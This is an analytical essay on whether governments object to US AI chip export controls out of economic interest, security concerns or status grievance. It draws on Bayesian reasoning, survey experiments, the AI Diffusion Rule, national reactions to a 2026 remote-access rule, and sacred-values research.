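Even the complete table could not show how much economic and security interests each contribute, because access to the chips changes both together. Access may also convey recognition, if Chinese officials see freedom to buy the chips as a right that comes with their country's rank. Part of the 40 points would then be a status effect. A case in which equally good chips were available from a third country would help separate that effect from the economic and security effects.

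Real observers have much less evidence. For most of the time since 2022, they have seen only the top left cell, with neither access nor recognition. When Washington changes its terms, other things usually change too, such as the quality of Chinese chips or the date of the next summit.

### How far one refusal should change an observer's mind

A single refusal can still be useful evidence. Bayes' rule shows how useful by combining what an observer believed beforehand with how likely the refusal would be under each explanation.

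Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that status dominates China's objection, in the sense that recognition would lower it more than access would. Washington then makes an equal-status offer, and Beijing refuses to drop its objection in return. The observer had judged that a refusal would have a probability of 0.3 if status dominates and 0.8 if it does not. The new probability that status dominates is:

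(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.15 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 27%

Of 200 hypothetical governments, 100 are motivated mainly by status. Thirty of these refuse, as do 80 of the other 100. Status is therefore the main motive for 30 of the 110 that refuse, or about 27%. If Beijing had accepted instead, the figure would have been 70 out of 90, or about 78%.

These numbers apply only if Beijing believed the offer. A government that cares about its rank may take a hollow offer as a further insult and be more likely to refuse it than a government that doesn't. Suppose that when Beijing sees the offer as insincere, the probability of refusal is 0.9 if status dominates and still 0.8 if it does not. The table gives the results, including those for an observer who thinks Beijing was equally likely to see the offer as sincere or insincere.

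| How Beijing saw the offer | Chance of refusal if status dominates | Chance of refusal if it does not | Probability that status dominates, after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 0.3 | 0.8 | 27% |
| Insincere | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| Either, with equal chance | 0.6 | 0.8 | 43% |

The same refusal can be evidence against a status motive, weak evidence for one, or almost no evidence either way. Observers should judge how credible an offer is before they learn the response. Otherwise they can too easily explain away an inconvenient refusal by saying that Beijing must have thought the offer insincere.

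Two independent refusals of sincere offers would lower the probability from 50% to about 12%, but repeated refusals may not be independent. If Beijing refused both offers because it had already decided to rely on Chinese chips, an observer would learn almost nothing from the second refusal. None of these figures is an estimate of λ. In the example with four combinations, recognition was worth up to 25 points even though status did not dominate.

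### An experiment that varied status alone

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by randomly varying people's concern about status while keeping everything else the same. Renshon (2015) did this in *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* with 77 members of a Harvard programme for senior officials and military officers, and 64 other Boston-area adults with a similar mix of age, sex and education. Most studies of this kind use students, who have far less power than the leaders they stand in for.

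Each participant first wrote a short essay. One randomly chosen group imagined an event at work that could lower their standing among colleagues, another imagined gaining status, and the rest described a typical day. Everyone then played the Island Game, starting with half an island and 100 soldiers worth ten cents each. On every turn, players could stop and keep their remaining money, or commit up to 15 soldiers to try to take more land. The prize for capturing the whole island was $200, but Renshon had set the odds so that players lost ground in every round, and nobody won it. The amount players spent therefore measured how far they persisted in a losing effort.

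Writing an essay about losing status, rather than about a typical day, lowered people's ratings of their own standing by about half a standard deviation, judging from the test statistic that Renshon reports. It also led them to say they valued status more. They spent more in the game on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the main text does not give it in dollars.

Renshon found that the effect of a status threat depended on power, which he measured by membership of the official group, the number of people a participant had supervised, and how powerful participants felt at work. Power made no detectable difference to spending among participants who wrote about a typical day, but among those who wrote about losing status, the powerful spent significantly less than the others. He concludes that power protects people from the effects of a status threat, and sees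 tentative signs that the threat made the less powerful spend more and the powerful spend less.

Participants were randomly assigned their essays, so a hidden material interest is unlikely to explain the result. It is still only modest evidence that fear of losing status makes people escalate, because the overall effect was not significant and the more striking result comes from comparing subgroups within a sample of 141 people split across three conditions.

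The experiment also does not measure λ. The game had nothing to do with the status loss the players had imagined, so they were not spending money to buy recognition. Renshon suggests they might have spent more because people value status more, think less clearly, or take bigger risks after a loss. A minister who was thinking less clearly or taking bigger risks might overreact to a purely material loss. The objection would then be stronger than the loss could explain, but a respectful gesture afterwards might not reduce it.

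How the researchers paid participants is relevant to the compensation test. They gave the Boston adults five dollars for showing up but gave the officials nothing, because they had been told that such a small payment would insult the officials.

### American pressure over China's currency

*The Impact of Economic Coercion on Public Opinion* (Gueorguiev, McDowell and Steinberg, 2020) compares a motive related to status with material ones. It uses a survey experiment with Chinese internet users to study how external threats affect support for changing currency policy. Washington had pressed China for years to let the renminbi rise, which would make Chinese exports more expensive abroad.

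The study examined three ways a threat might work. It could alter people's interests, for example by making it costly to leave the policy as it is. It could activate their national identity, so that they resist because a foreign power is pushing them. Or it could give them information about who would gain and lose from the change. The results strongly supported the information explanation, in which threats can reduce support for a new policy because people revise their beliefs about who benefits. If Americans want a stronger renminbi enough to threaten China over it, a Chinese citizen may reasonably suspect that it would be good for America and bad for China.

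An observer who saw only the fall in support could easily have attributed it to wounded national pride, which could also have caused it. A more respectful request should help if people resist out of pride. But if they resist because they think they would lose, they need evidence that they would gain, and making a threat more polite would not help. The same expectation of loss could affect a proposal to limit AI development, because the harder Washington pushes for it, the more Chinese citizens may suspect that the limits protect an American lead.

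The result does not rule out national feeling as a motive. People who already distrust the United States are probably quicker to assume that whatever helps it must hurt China. The experiment also concerned exchange rates, which people readily discuss in terms of winners and losers, so a threat over a more symbolic issue might have a different effect.

The Chinese government did not behave like the survey respondents. In April 2010 Timothy Geithner, the US Treasury secretary, delayed a report that could have named China a currency manipulator, while the threat of tariffs remained. On 19 June the Chinese central bank announced a more flexible exchange rate, and by mid-October the renminbi had risen by about 3% against the dollar. *China's Response to U.S. Pressure to Revalue the RMB* attributes the change to the continuing threat. But the delay was also something like a face-saving concession,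 because it spared Beijing from appearing to give in to a public accusation. Since material pressure and respectful treatment came together, the episode cannot show which mattered more.

### Whether results from individuals apply to governments

Both experiments studied individuals, and governments may behave differently. Ward (2019), in *Logics of stratified identity management in world politics*, criticises the leading theories of status for applying findings about individual psychology to whole states. China's response to a chip rule may result from an argument between the commerce ministry, the army and several large companies, in which an official who feels insulted may lose to one who needs the chips.

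Renshon answers that leaders identify so closely with their states that they feel a threat to national status as a threat to their own. He accepts that if they feel threats to national status less strongly than threats to their own, his experiment overestimates the effect when only the state's status is at stake.

Evidence about states partly fits the finding about power. In the roundtable on Renshon's later book, Kathleen Powers asked whether power also protects strong states from status threats. She cited an analysis in the book where small states were more likely to start military disputes when they had less status than their resources would suggest, while major powers seemed unaffected. She also noted that another of the book's tests gave a different result for major powers, so the pattern is uncertain.

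Renshon suggests that the leaders of a rising power may worry less about status because they expect their position to improve, which might explain why China sometimes seems to seek less status than it could. If so, the strength of a government's status grievance may depend on its material conditions. Chinese officials who are confident in their own chip industry might ignore a slight that would have angered them during a shortage, so evidence from 2022 might be a poor guide to 2026.

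Groups also differ from individuals in where they can get recognition. In *The Grammar of Status Competition*, Beaumont (2020) points out that a person cannot be a great comedian if nobody else laughs, but a nation's citizens can recognise its greatness among themselves. A government can therefore gain legitimacy at home from a ranking that foreigners ignore. His later article describes how the British government called itself a leader in nuclear disarmament while acquiring a new nuclear weapons system. Few foreigners accepted the claim, but it helped to justify the weapons to the government's anti-nuclear supporters. If the Chinese leadership mainly wants recognition from its own citizens, an equal-status offer from Washington could fail even though status matters a great deal to the leadership.

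Public opinion is relevant, but observers need to measure it properly. Gueorguiev's *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* reports that survey respondents are less emotional about relations with the United States than the Chinese internet suggests. Surveys also showed that pessimism about cooperation and dislike of the other country are correlated but distinct. Angry posts about a chip rule are therefore a poor measure of how much Chinese citizens would sacrifice for national rank.

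Experiments can show that a motive is capable of changing behaviour and can help an observer choose sensible probabilities for Bayes' rule. But to estimate the Chinese government's λ, the observer needs evidence about what that government does.

### What each motive predicts

The table shows the behavior to expect from a government with a single motive. Real governments usually have several, so their behavior will be mixed, and different motives sometimes predict the same behavior. For example, a government may reject an offer of chips because it fears depending on the supplier or because the terms humiliate it. An observer could distinguish these motives by looking at how the government responds to an offer of the same chips on more respectful terms but with no better guarantee of supply. A government worried about dependence should still refuse, while one that objected to its treatment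 should accept.

| Kind of evidence | Economic interest | Security interest | Status grievance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the loss | The objection grows with lost income and growth | The objection grows with military value and dependence on the supplier, even if sales are small | The objection can be strong when losses are small, if the treatment is openly unequal |
| Equal-status offer with unchanged material terms | Little change | Little change | The objection falls, if the offer is credible and of the right kind |
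| Private compared with public positions | Private talks focus on prices, quantities and licences | Private talks focus on secure supply, hidden access and military uses | Officials also press for equal rank and treatment in private |
| Offer of access to chips | The government accepts if price and quality are good | The government refuses or limits purchases that would deepen its dependence | The government accepts on equal terms and may refuse useful chips on demeaning ones |

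## Comparing the size of the objection with the size of the loss

If governments object to AI controls because of what they lose, those that lose more should object more. An observer can test this by estimating how much each country loses from a control and checking whether objections grow with the loss. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 suits this test because it gave well over a hundred countries the same rank and the same chip allowance, even though their plans for AI differed widely.

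The test amounts to drawing a line through points on a graph:

O = a + bL

In the equation O = a + bL, O is the strength of a country's objection, L is its loss, and b is how much the objection grows with each unit of loss. The constant, a, is the objection that would remain if the loss were zero. Among countries that receive the same treatment, a status grievance would be part of the constant, along with a dislike of unfairness or anything else they have in common.

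Poor estimates of the loss can inflate a, the objection at zero loss. Suppose no government cares about status, each point of loss causes one point of objection, and the average loss is 20. If half the variation in the observer's estimates is random error, fitting a line by least squares gives a slope of 0.5 instead of 1. The line still passes through the average loss and average objection, both 20, so its value at zero loss is 20 − 0.5 × 20 = 10. The observer could mistake those ten points for status grievance, though they come entirely from errors in the estimates.

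The size of an objection is hard to measure too, because Chinese ministries use nearly the same stock phrases for large and small losses. Retaliation or a cancelled summit is a better measure than the wording of a statement, because it requires the government to give something up.

### What the controls cost firms

Share prices give one estimate of loss, because they fall when investors expect lower profits. Matteo Crosignani and colleagues, in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), followed American companies whose Chinese customers had come under US export controls. In the weeks after the announcements, the suppliers' shares lost about 2.5% more than market movements would explain, or $130 billion in total. Lost sales give another estimate. Nvidia told investors in May 2025 that the controls on its H20 chip would reduce its sales by about $8 billion in a single quarter.

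American chipmakers also protested against the Diffusion Rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025) quotes its president, John Neuffer, as "deeply disappointed". The rule put the United States in the top tier, so a slight to national status cannot explain his disappointment. Companies that stand to lose sales can evidently object in language as strong as many governments use.

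Losses at Chinese companies are harder to tie to a particular control. When Alibaba cancelled a plan to list its cloud business separately in November 2023, it blamed the previous month's tightening of chip controls, and its New York shares fell about 9% that day. But the family trust of its co-founder Jack Ma had also just disclosed a plan to sell shares, and some investors had wanted the listing to go ahead.

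The most specific estimate of the loss from the remote-access rule of November 2026 is a delay in model releases. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects that interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses overseas computing power entirely. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that Chinese models could lag their competitors by up to nine months.

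Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete loss of access, but under the rule Chinese companies can still rent smaller clusters without a licence, and Washington may license some larger ones. A company that hopes for help from Beijing also has a reason to give a pessimistic estimate.

Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters (the values set during training) in November, but the launch has been delayed. One of The Business Times' sources attributes the delay partly to American companies' safeguards against distillation, which are not a government control, and says the new chip restrictions could push the launch into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI has released a model with 750 billion parameters whose new design lets it match models about three times its size. If engineers can adapt in this way, the eventual loss will be smaller than one would expect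 from the number of missing chips.

### Chinese companies that gain from the controls

Controls on Nvidia's chips help the Chinese companies that compete with it. Cambricon, which designs AI chips in Beijing, reported revenue of 2.9 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, more than forty times the figure a year earlier. But American policy also restricts Cambricon, since Washington has put it on the Entity List, which limits its access to foreign factories.

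Companies that use chips and companies that make them talk about the controls differently. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI developer DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. That December, the China Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents domestic chipmakers, joined other trade bodies in warning that American chips were no longer safe or reliable. Its members would gain if Chinese customers stopped buying American chips.

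The controls imply the same rank for China whichever company is speaking, so rank cannot explain why the companies' objections differ. They probably differ because of what each company buys or sells. That is evidence of economic interest among firms, though the government may still have its own motives.

The relevant loss is also net of any domestic gains. Suppose chip users lose $10 billion a year and domestic chipmakers gain $4 billion. The country loses $6 billion overall, but a government that badly wants its own chip industry may value the chipmakers' gain at much more than $4 billion and protest very little. An observer who counted only the users' loss would expect a stronger protest.

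### The three tiers and the chip caps

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* calls the Diffusion Rule's three tiers "First-Class, Coach, and No Ticket". Most countries were in the middle tier, below the 18 close partners and above embargoed states such as China.

Each middle-tier country could import the equivalent of 49,901 H100s in total through 2027, according to CSIS figures reported by the market research firm TrendForce. That is about 0.3% of the world's present AI computing capacity and would need roughly 70 megawatts of electricity. The limit was the same for India, Switzerland and Yemen.

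There were several ways around the cap. A buyer only had to notify the US government to order up to 1,699 H100-equivalents, and such orders did not count towards the national cap. A government could double its cap by aligning its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with Washington's (Notes from Poland, *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries*, 2025). Approved companies could obtain separate allowances, so the big American cloud companies could build in a middle-tier country without using up its cap, provided they kept no more than 7% of their computing power there.

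The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". American officials saw the ranking itself as harmful, although they also had political reasons to disparage their predecessors' work. The withdrawal removed the ranking and the caps together, so we cannot tell from other governments' relief which had bothered them more.

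### Countries that seemed unlikely to reach the cap

The allowance looked generous for some middle-tier countries. Switzerland's largest public supercomputer, Alps, has about 10,750 chips comparable to the H100, so the Swiss could have bought four more machines of that size under the allowance. In Euronews (2025), the analyst Antonia Hmaidi called Washington's choice of European countries "baffling", but said that Portugal would not be buying big data centres at that point. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, published by PISM, a state-funded research institute in Warsaw, judged the short-term consequences for Poland "minor".

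The United Arab Emirates was in the same tier but had much larger plans. In May 2025, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, ten times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed in three years. The one-fifth intended for the Emirati company G42 would alone have been twice that three-year allowance.

Tom's Hardware's *EU protests new US AI chip restrictions* reports that the European Commission protested as soon as the rule appeared. The Emirates relied more on bargaining, and in March 2025 they promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. If objections simply followed losses, the Emirates should have protested much more than Europe.

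Some of the reaction in Poland was plainly about rank. The headline of Polskie Radio's *U.S. AI chip export curbs place Poland in 'second tier'* (2025) put the country "alongside Mongolia, Nigeria", although sharing a tier with them did not reduce the number of chips Poland could get. The broadcaster also wrongly described the cap as annual, which made it seem about three times as generous as it was. Its audience therefore had even less reason to fear a shortage, but could still take offence at Poland being grouped with those countries.

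The commentary newsletter brawlstreetjournal complained in *No AI Chips for You* that Washington had capped Poland's access to chips although Poland had been a close ally since 1989 and had joined the invasion of Iraq. This might be a claim to a place among trusted allies, a demand for a fair return on Poland's contributions, or both. In one text, PISM called the exclusion of many EU members "questionable" and found the effects on Poland minor.

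These objections may reflect status grievance, because the cap did not seem to bind. But they come from journalists and researchers, so they do not show how much the Polish government cared about the ranking.

### Reasons to object to a cap with room to spare

A government may object to a cap because it expects to reach it later. Hmaidi thought Portugal might well be buying big data centres in five years, but plans for one came sooner. In October 2025 the British company Nscale announced that it would install 12,600 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for Microsoft at Sines, on the Portuguese coast. Each chip counts for more than two H100s by the rule's measure, so this one site would hold more than half of Portugal's allowance. Microsoft might have brought the chips in under a separate allowance, but Portugal could not have relied on that in January.

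Poland's position changed as well. In February 2025 the European Commission announced plans for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and Poland and the Baltic states later proposed to host one. Suppose that in January a Polish official had put the chance of such a project at one in five, and that it would have needed at least 50,000 chips more than the basic allowance. The expected shortfall was then 10,000 chips, worth about $300 million at $30,000 each, even though the cap would probably never have limited Poland's purchases.

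Investors might also have avoided second-tier countries. Spain was in the top tier and Portugal was not, so a company choosing where to build a data centre had reason to prefer Spain even if its first building would fit under the Portuguese cap. The company might want to expand later, and it would face more paperwork in Portugal. A Portuguese minister who complained about the tier could have been worried about losing the investment. That would be a concern for instrumental status, and a firm American promise to license every Portuguese project should have ended it.

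The European Commission had a legal reason to object. EU treaties prohibit quantitative restrictions on trade between member states, but under the Diffusion Rule a company could have needed an American licence to move chips from Germany to Poland. PISM counted 17 of the 27 members under restrictions and wrote that the division "strikes at the unity of the EU". The Commission's job includes protecting the single market, so it would probably have protested even if no one in Poland had wanted more chips.

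Washington could have helped to separate this legal complaint from a complaint about rank by letting chips move freely within the EU while keeping Poland in the second tier for direct purchases. Polish companies could then have bought through Germany, and investors would have had little to fear. Any remaining Polish objection would have been mostly about the country's second-tier rank.

Nobody tried this, and the later plans for Portugal and Poland make future demand a serious explanation for the objections. The Diffusion Rule is therefore weak evidence that status motivated these governments, though it is better evidence that the ranking offended some of the people who wrote about it.

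### Reactions to the November 2026 rule

In November 2026, Washington's remote-access rule threatened existing business by making it harder for data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to serve Chinese customers. It also publicly described the five countries as places with a high risk of diversion to China. A government that cared about either money or status therefore had reason to protest.

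The first official responses were mild. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports those of Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (AsiaOne, 2026) covers Malaysia's response, and *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) covers Brazil's.

| Country | Official response in the first days |
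|---|---|
| Singapore | It takes its reputation seriously and does not condone companies that use it to evade other countries' laws |
| Malaysia | Data centres should comply, and the government will ask Washington for clarification |
| Thailand | It was "prepared" and does not want to be a hub for sending American chips on to China |
| Indonesia | It is reviewing the rule and consulting industry |
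| Brazil | It is assessing the impact |

Malaysia has a great deal to lose. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that data centres and cloud computing made up RM123.5 billion, or 35.2%, of the investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026. A former manager of a Malaysian project told him that up to half the future capacity already under contract in South-east Asia "may not happen". Operators had reserved electricity expecting Chinese clients to use about half of it. The loss may be smaller for data centres that serve social media or online shops, and some owners are already looking for American tenants.

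The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, nevertheless said that the rule would give investors "clear direction". The closest he came to a grievance was asking for proof that tenants in Malaysia had re-exported chips. "We cannot simply accuse," he said. On 24 November Washington blacklisted three companies in Malaysia over suspected diversion, and in response his ministry arranged for data-centre operators to be told not to serve them.

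Malaysia has good reasons to keep its objections quiet. The United States is its largest foreign investor, investing about RM60 billion in the same nine months, compared with about RM38 billion from China. Malaysian companies will need American officials to approve their licences. The rule also followed reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company with a Malaysian branch, had diverted Nvidia chips to China, which the company denies. A minister who attacked the rule that week might have seemed to be defending smugglers.

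When Singapore spoke about its standing, its concern was mainly economic rather than a status grievance. It was defending a reputation for enforcing the law, which brings in foreign companies. Experts in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* (2026) also mention reputational risk alongside damage to the region's AI plans. If Singapore could keep the business, the main reason for its concern would disappear.

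In Brazil, much of the potential loss is in the future. Queiroz, in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (2026), explains that the government plans to spend about R$1 billion on supercomputing and offers incentives for new data centres. He adds that Washington identified no Brazilian company involved in diversion. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely reason for Brazil's inclusion is a project at the port of Pecém in Ceará state. Souza, in *Data center no Brasil*, points to a data centre there for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

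Queiroz also points out that a Brazilian company may need a licence for chips that an American competitor can bring into Brazil without one. This could offend a government that expects its own companies to receive at least equal treatment at home, but it also puts those companies at a commercial disadvantage. An exemption for Brazilian buyers would remove both problems, so it could not show which mattered more.

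Brazilian commentary was harsher than the government's first response. The economist Igor Lucena told Galão (2026), in *Batalha da IA coloca Brasil na mira de Trump*, that the rule could be among the toughest sanctions the United States had ever imposed on Brazil. His reason was material, since he said that without the chips Brazil could develop only AI of low or medium complexity. A week later Galão (2026), in *Batalha dos chips e guerra comercial reacendem briga Lula-Trump*, described the chip rule and a trade dispute as reviving the quarrel between Lula and Trump. Because the two disputes overlapped, we can infer little about the chip rule alone from the strength of Brazil's later objections.

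### Quiet losers and loud bargainers

Europe protested against a rule that would have cost most of its members little at first, while Malaysia told companies to comply with one that threatened a large industry. In these two cases, the objection was weaker where the potential loss was larger. Material interest does not predict that, and status does not explain it either, because Washington had slighted Malaysia too. Differences in power explain it better, because the EU can criticise Washington at less risk than a middle-sized country whose companies need American licences.

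An observer can partly allow for this by comparing countries that depend on the United States to a similar degree, or by comparing one country's responses to several rules. Even then, a government may complain only in private, as the Emirates' preference for bargaining suggests.

Strong objections can also mislead, because a government may exaggerate its anger to get a better deal. When China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule, it also asked for talks. Xi was about to meet Trump, and a tariff truce was due to expire in January, as Stanciuc reports. If the anger was mainly a bargaining tactic, it should fade once Beijing gets something it wants, such as lower tariffs, even if the chip rule stays. If China keeps retaliating in ways that hurt itself when there is nothing left to bargain for, exaggeration becomes less likely, but an observer would still have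 to determine whether Beijing was defending its rank or its supply of chips.

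## Offers of equality and face-saving terms without material gain

The most direct way to test for a status grievance is to offer the objector equal status while leaving its material losses unchanged, so that nobody has to estimate those losses. If the objection then weakens, at least part of it was about status.

States rarely make such offers, but some gestures come close. In 1905 Britain and Japan raised their legations in each other's capitals to embassies, which states then mostly reserved for relations between great powers. The diplomats kept doing much the same work. The change still had a little material value, because an ambassador outranked a minister and could expect easier access to the host government.

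The other side also has to believe the offer. In 2000 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, seemed to apologise to Iran for past offences, but she also complained that unelected people still controlled Iran's army, courts and police. *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution* (Atran, Axelrod and Davis, 2007) quotes a former Iranian diplomat who said that Iran's leaders took this as a call for a coup.

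People also discount gestures that seem to serve the giver. *Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008) reports that after the Kashmir earthquake of October 2005, villagers said American helicopters and US aid agency signs showed that Washington was trying to buy their support. But they praised Cuban doctors, who came and left without speeches or signs.

An offer of equal status must also be public, because a country's rank depends on what others believe. A private letter from one president to another may soothe the recipient, but it cannot raise the country's standing. Making the offer in public is politically difficult for a leader, since voters and allies see it too. The leader is therefore tempted to word it vaguely, which makes it look insincere.

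A face-saving concession is easier to arrange than an offer of equality. It lets a government accept a loss without appearing to submit, but it may not change the government's rank. If a government accepts a bad deal after the wording changes, appearances mattered to it, but perhaps only because its leaders feared their rivals at home.

### Peace deals with money or recognition added

Psychologists have run something close to this test with Palestinians and Israelis. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Participants read hypothetical peace deals that required their own side to make a painful compromise. The researchers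 then measured their anger, disgust and support for violent opposition.

The researchers randomly assigned a third of the participants to read a plain deal, a third to read the same deal with money or some other benefit added, and a third to read the plain deal with a symbolic concession from the other side. They ran two experiments in each sample, and the table describes one from each.

| Sample | Plain deal | Benefit added | Symbolic concession added |
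|---|---|---|---|
| Palestinian students | Two states; Palestinians recognise a sacred Jewish right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for the wrongs done to them |
| Israeli settlers | Two states; Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians renounce their right of return, which is sacred to them |
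| Palestinian refugees | Two states; Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel renounces what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

Ginges and colleagues designed the symbolic concessions to have no material value. In every version of the settlers' deal, for example, Israel would take in no refugees, so a Palestinian renunciation of the right of return would have no practical effect. A minor objection is that renouncing a claim makes it harder to revive later.

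The results depended on whether people treated the issue as a sacred value, meaning that they refused to trade it for peace however much their people would gain. The land was sacred to 46% of the settlers. Jerusalem and the right of return were both sacred to 54% of the students, and the right of return was sacred to more than 80% of the refugees. The remaining participants also opposed the compromises but did not rule out accepting them if their people gained enough.

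An added benefit made people without a sacred value less hostile to the deal, as an economist would expect, but made those who held a sacred value angrier and more supportive of violence. A symbolic concession made the people who held a sacred value less hostile. It multiplied the odds of intense anger and disgust among students by 0.518, of intense support for a violent response among settlers by 0.25, and of joy at news of a suicide attack among refugees by 0.519. If 20 in every 100 people had reacted in each of these ways to the deal alone, about 11, 6 and 11 would have done so with the symbolic concession.

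These figures measure extreme opposition, so they do not show that anyone would have voted for the deal. The evidence on violence is also less consistent than that on anger. The researchers report that symbolic concessions reduced support for violence among refugees and settlers, though the result for settlers was borderline. They report no such effect for students.

The symbolic concessions did not seem to make participants more confident that the two sides would carry out the deal peacefully. This counts against the explanation that Palestinian participants valued an Israeli apology only because it made Israel seem more likely to keep its side of the bargain.

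It is less clear that they valued it for reasons of status. Ginges and colleagues had based their prediction on fairness, expecting people to resent a sacred loss less if the other side suffered a similar one. The settlers' deal fits that explanation well, because a Palestinian renunciation would not raise Israel's rank. The students' deal has more to do with status, since it offers recognition of a right to statehood and an apology for past treatment. To separate the two motives, researchers would need to test one deal in which the other side gives up something sacred without showing respect, and another in which it shows respect but gives up nothing.

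### What leaders wanted besides an apology

Because leaders may think differently from the people they lead, Atran and colleagues asked leaders in Syria, the Palestinian territories and Israel about similar trades in February 2007, and checked quotations with 14 of them. The leaders mostly answered as the survey respondents had, but they saw a symbolic concession as a condition for opening serious talks and expected material concessions afterwards.

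Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, refused a peace without a right of return. When the interviewers added substantial American aid to the offer, he refused more emphatically: "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount." He agreed that an Israeli apology would be important, "but only as a beginning", because Palestinians had lost houses and land and somebody had to do something about that.

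Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of the Israeli opposition, said in an interview that he would seriously consider a two-state solution on the 1967 borders if all the main Palestinian factions recognised the Jewish people's right to a state. He wanted proof that they meant it, including new textbooks. He also wanted the border moved so that shoulder-fired missiles could not reach Israel's main airport. Atran and Ginges (2009) left out this last demand when they retold the interview for newspaper readers in *How Words Could End a War*, which makes his answer look more symbolic than it was.

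Both men therefore combined a demand for recognition with a material demand, and neither would have accepted words alone. Israel itself had once put the symbolic demand first. Although the new state was desperately poor, it insisted that West Germany publicly express contrition for the murder of Europe's Jews before any discussion of money. It later accepted large payments.

A leader who calls something sacred may be holding out for a better offer, and Atran and Axelrod acknowledge that politicians exploit sacred values in this way. They object to explaining every refusal as bargaining. If an economist says that a poor man who turns down a fortune is trading it for glory, the theory fits whatever he does and predicts nothing. Their point is fair, but it does not help an observer decide whether a particular leader is bluffing. The observer can tell only if the leader loses something by refusing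 and the offer is one that a bluffer would accept.

### Money, sanctions and Iran's nuclear programme

Iran's nuclear programme is a more useful comparison for AI chips than land or holy cities, which have been sacred for centuries, because it is modern technology that foreign governments tried to restrict. In *Emerging sacred values*, the first study of this case, Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009) asked 75 Iranians about a deal in which Iran gave up the programme and the United States drastically cut its military aid to Israel. Half of the participants read a version that added $40 billion from the European Union. Eleven per cent said Iran should not stop the programme however great the benefits. In this group, those who read the version with the money predicted more anger among Iranians than those who read the version without it, but the group was only eight people.

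In a larger, later study, *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) questioned 1,418 Iranians about nuclear energy and another 579 about nuclear weapons. The energy programme was sacred to 14% of the first group, and a weapons programme to 13% of the second. All participants read about a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up the same kind of programme. Some were also told that the United Nations would pay Iran $40 billion, and others that it would impose more sanctions if Iran refused.

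Money and threats had similar effects, so the researchers analyzed them together. Among people who held nuclear energy sacred, but not those who held nuclear weapons sacred, adding either to the deal lowered approval of it and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. Participants also said more often that Iran needed nuclear energy to be respected than that it needed nuclear weapons for this, which suggests that status contributed to the reaction.

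The contrast between energy and weapons is weaker than it sounds. Only 75 people held weapons sacred, and a direct comparison of the two experiments found no statistically significant difference in the effect of money and threats, though the difference for anger came close. The participants were also unusual. The researchers recruited them online, 83% were men, and more than two-fifths lived outside Iran.

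None of these Iranians read a version with an apology or a recognition of Iran's rights, so the experiments show that payments and threats can backfire in a dispute over a modern technology, but not that symbolic equality would have worked better. The 2009 study recommends symbolic gestures based on the Israeli and Palestinian results. Most of the Iranian participants did not regard the programme as sacred, and the extra money made little difference to them. Dehghani and colleagues argue that the minority who did could still be influential, because they felt closer to the regime.

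### How a Chinese leader could back down

Face-saving terms are easier to study in China than sacred values, because researchers can hold the concession fixed and change only the reason for it. *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston, 2017) reports a 2015 survey experiment that did this for a crisis between China and Japan. Participants judged a Chinese leader who backed down, and the researchers compared approval under each justification with approval when the leader gave none of them. The classification in the middle column is a judgement about what each reason appeals to.

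| The leader's reason for backing down | What it appeals to | Approval compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict would harm China's development | Material interest | Higher |
| China will use economic sanctions instead of force | Both, since sanctions cost less than war and still punish Japan | Higher |
| China is a peaceful nation | Face | Higher |
| China accepts mediation by the United Nations | Mostly face, since China yields to the UN and not to Japan | Higher |
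| The United States has made military threats | Material interest, with a loss of face | Lower |

Material and face-saving reasons both raised approval of backing down, so these citizens evidently cared about more than one thing. The most informative result is the response to an American threat. A threat makes fighting more dangerous, so people who weighed only the material consequences should have found backing down more sensible. Instead, approval fell below the baseline, especially among nationalists and hawks. Quek and Johnston conclude that if public opinion constrains Chinese leaders, American threats may make it harder for them to back down.

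A dislike of submission would explain the result, but so would concern for China's reputation, which an offer of equal rank would not protect.

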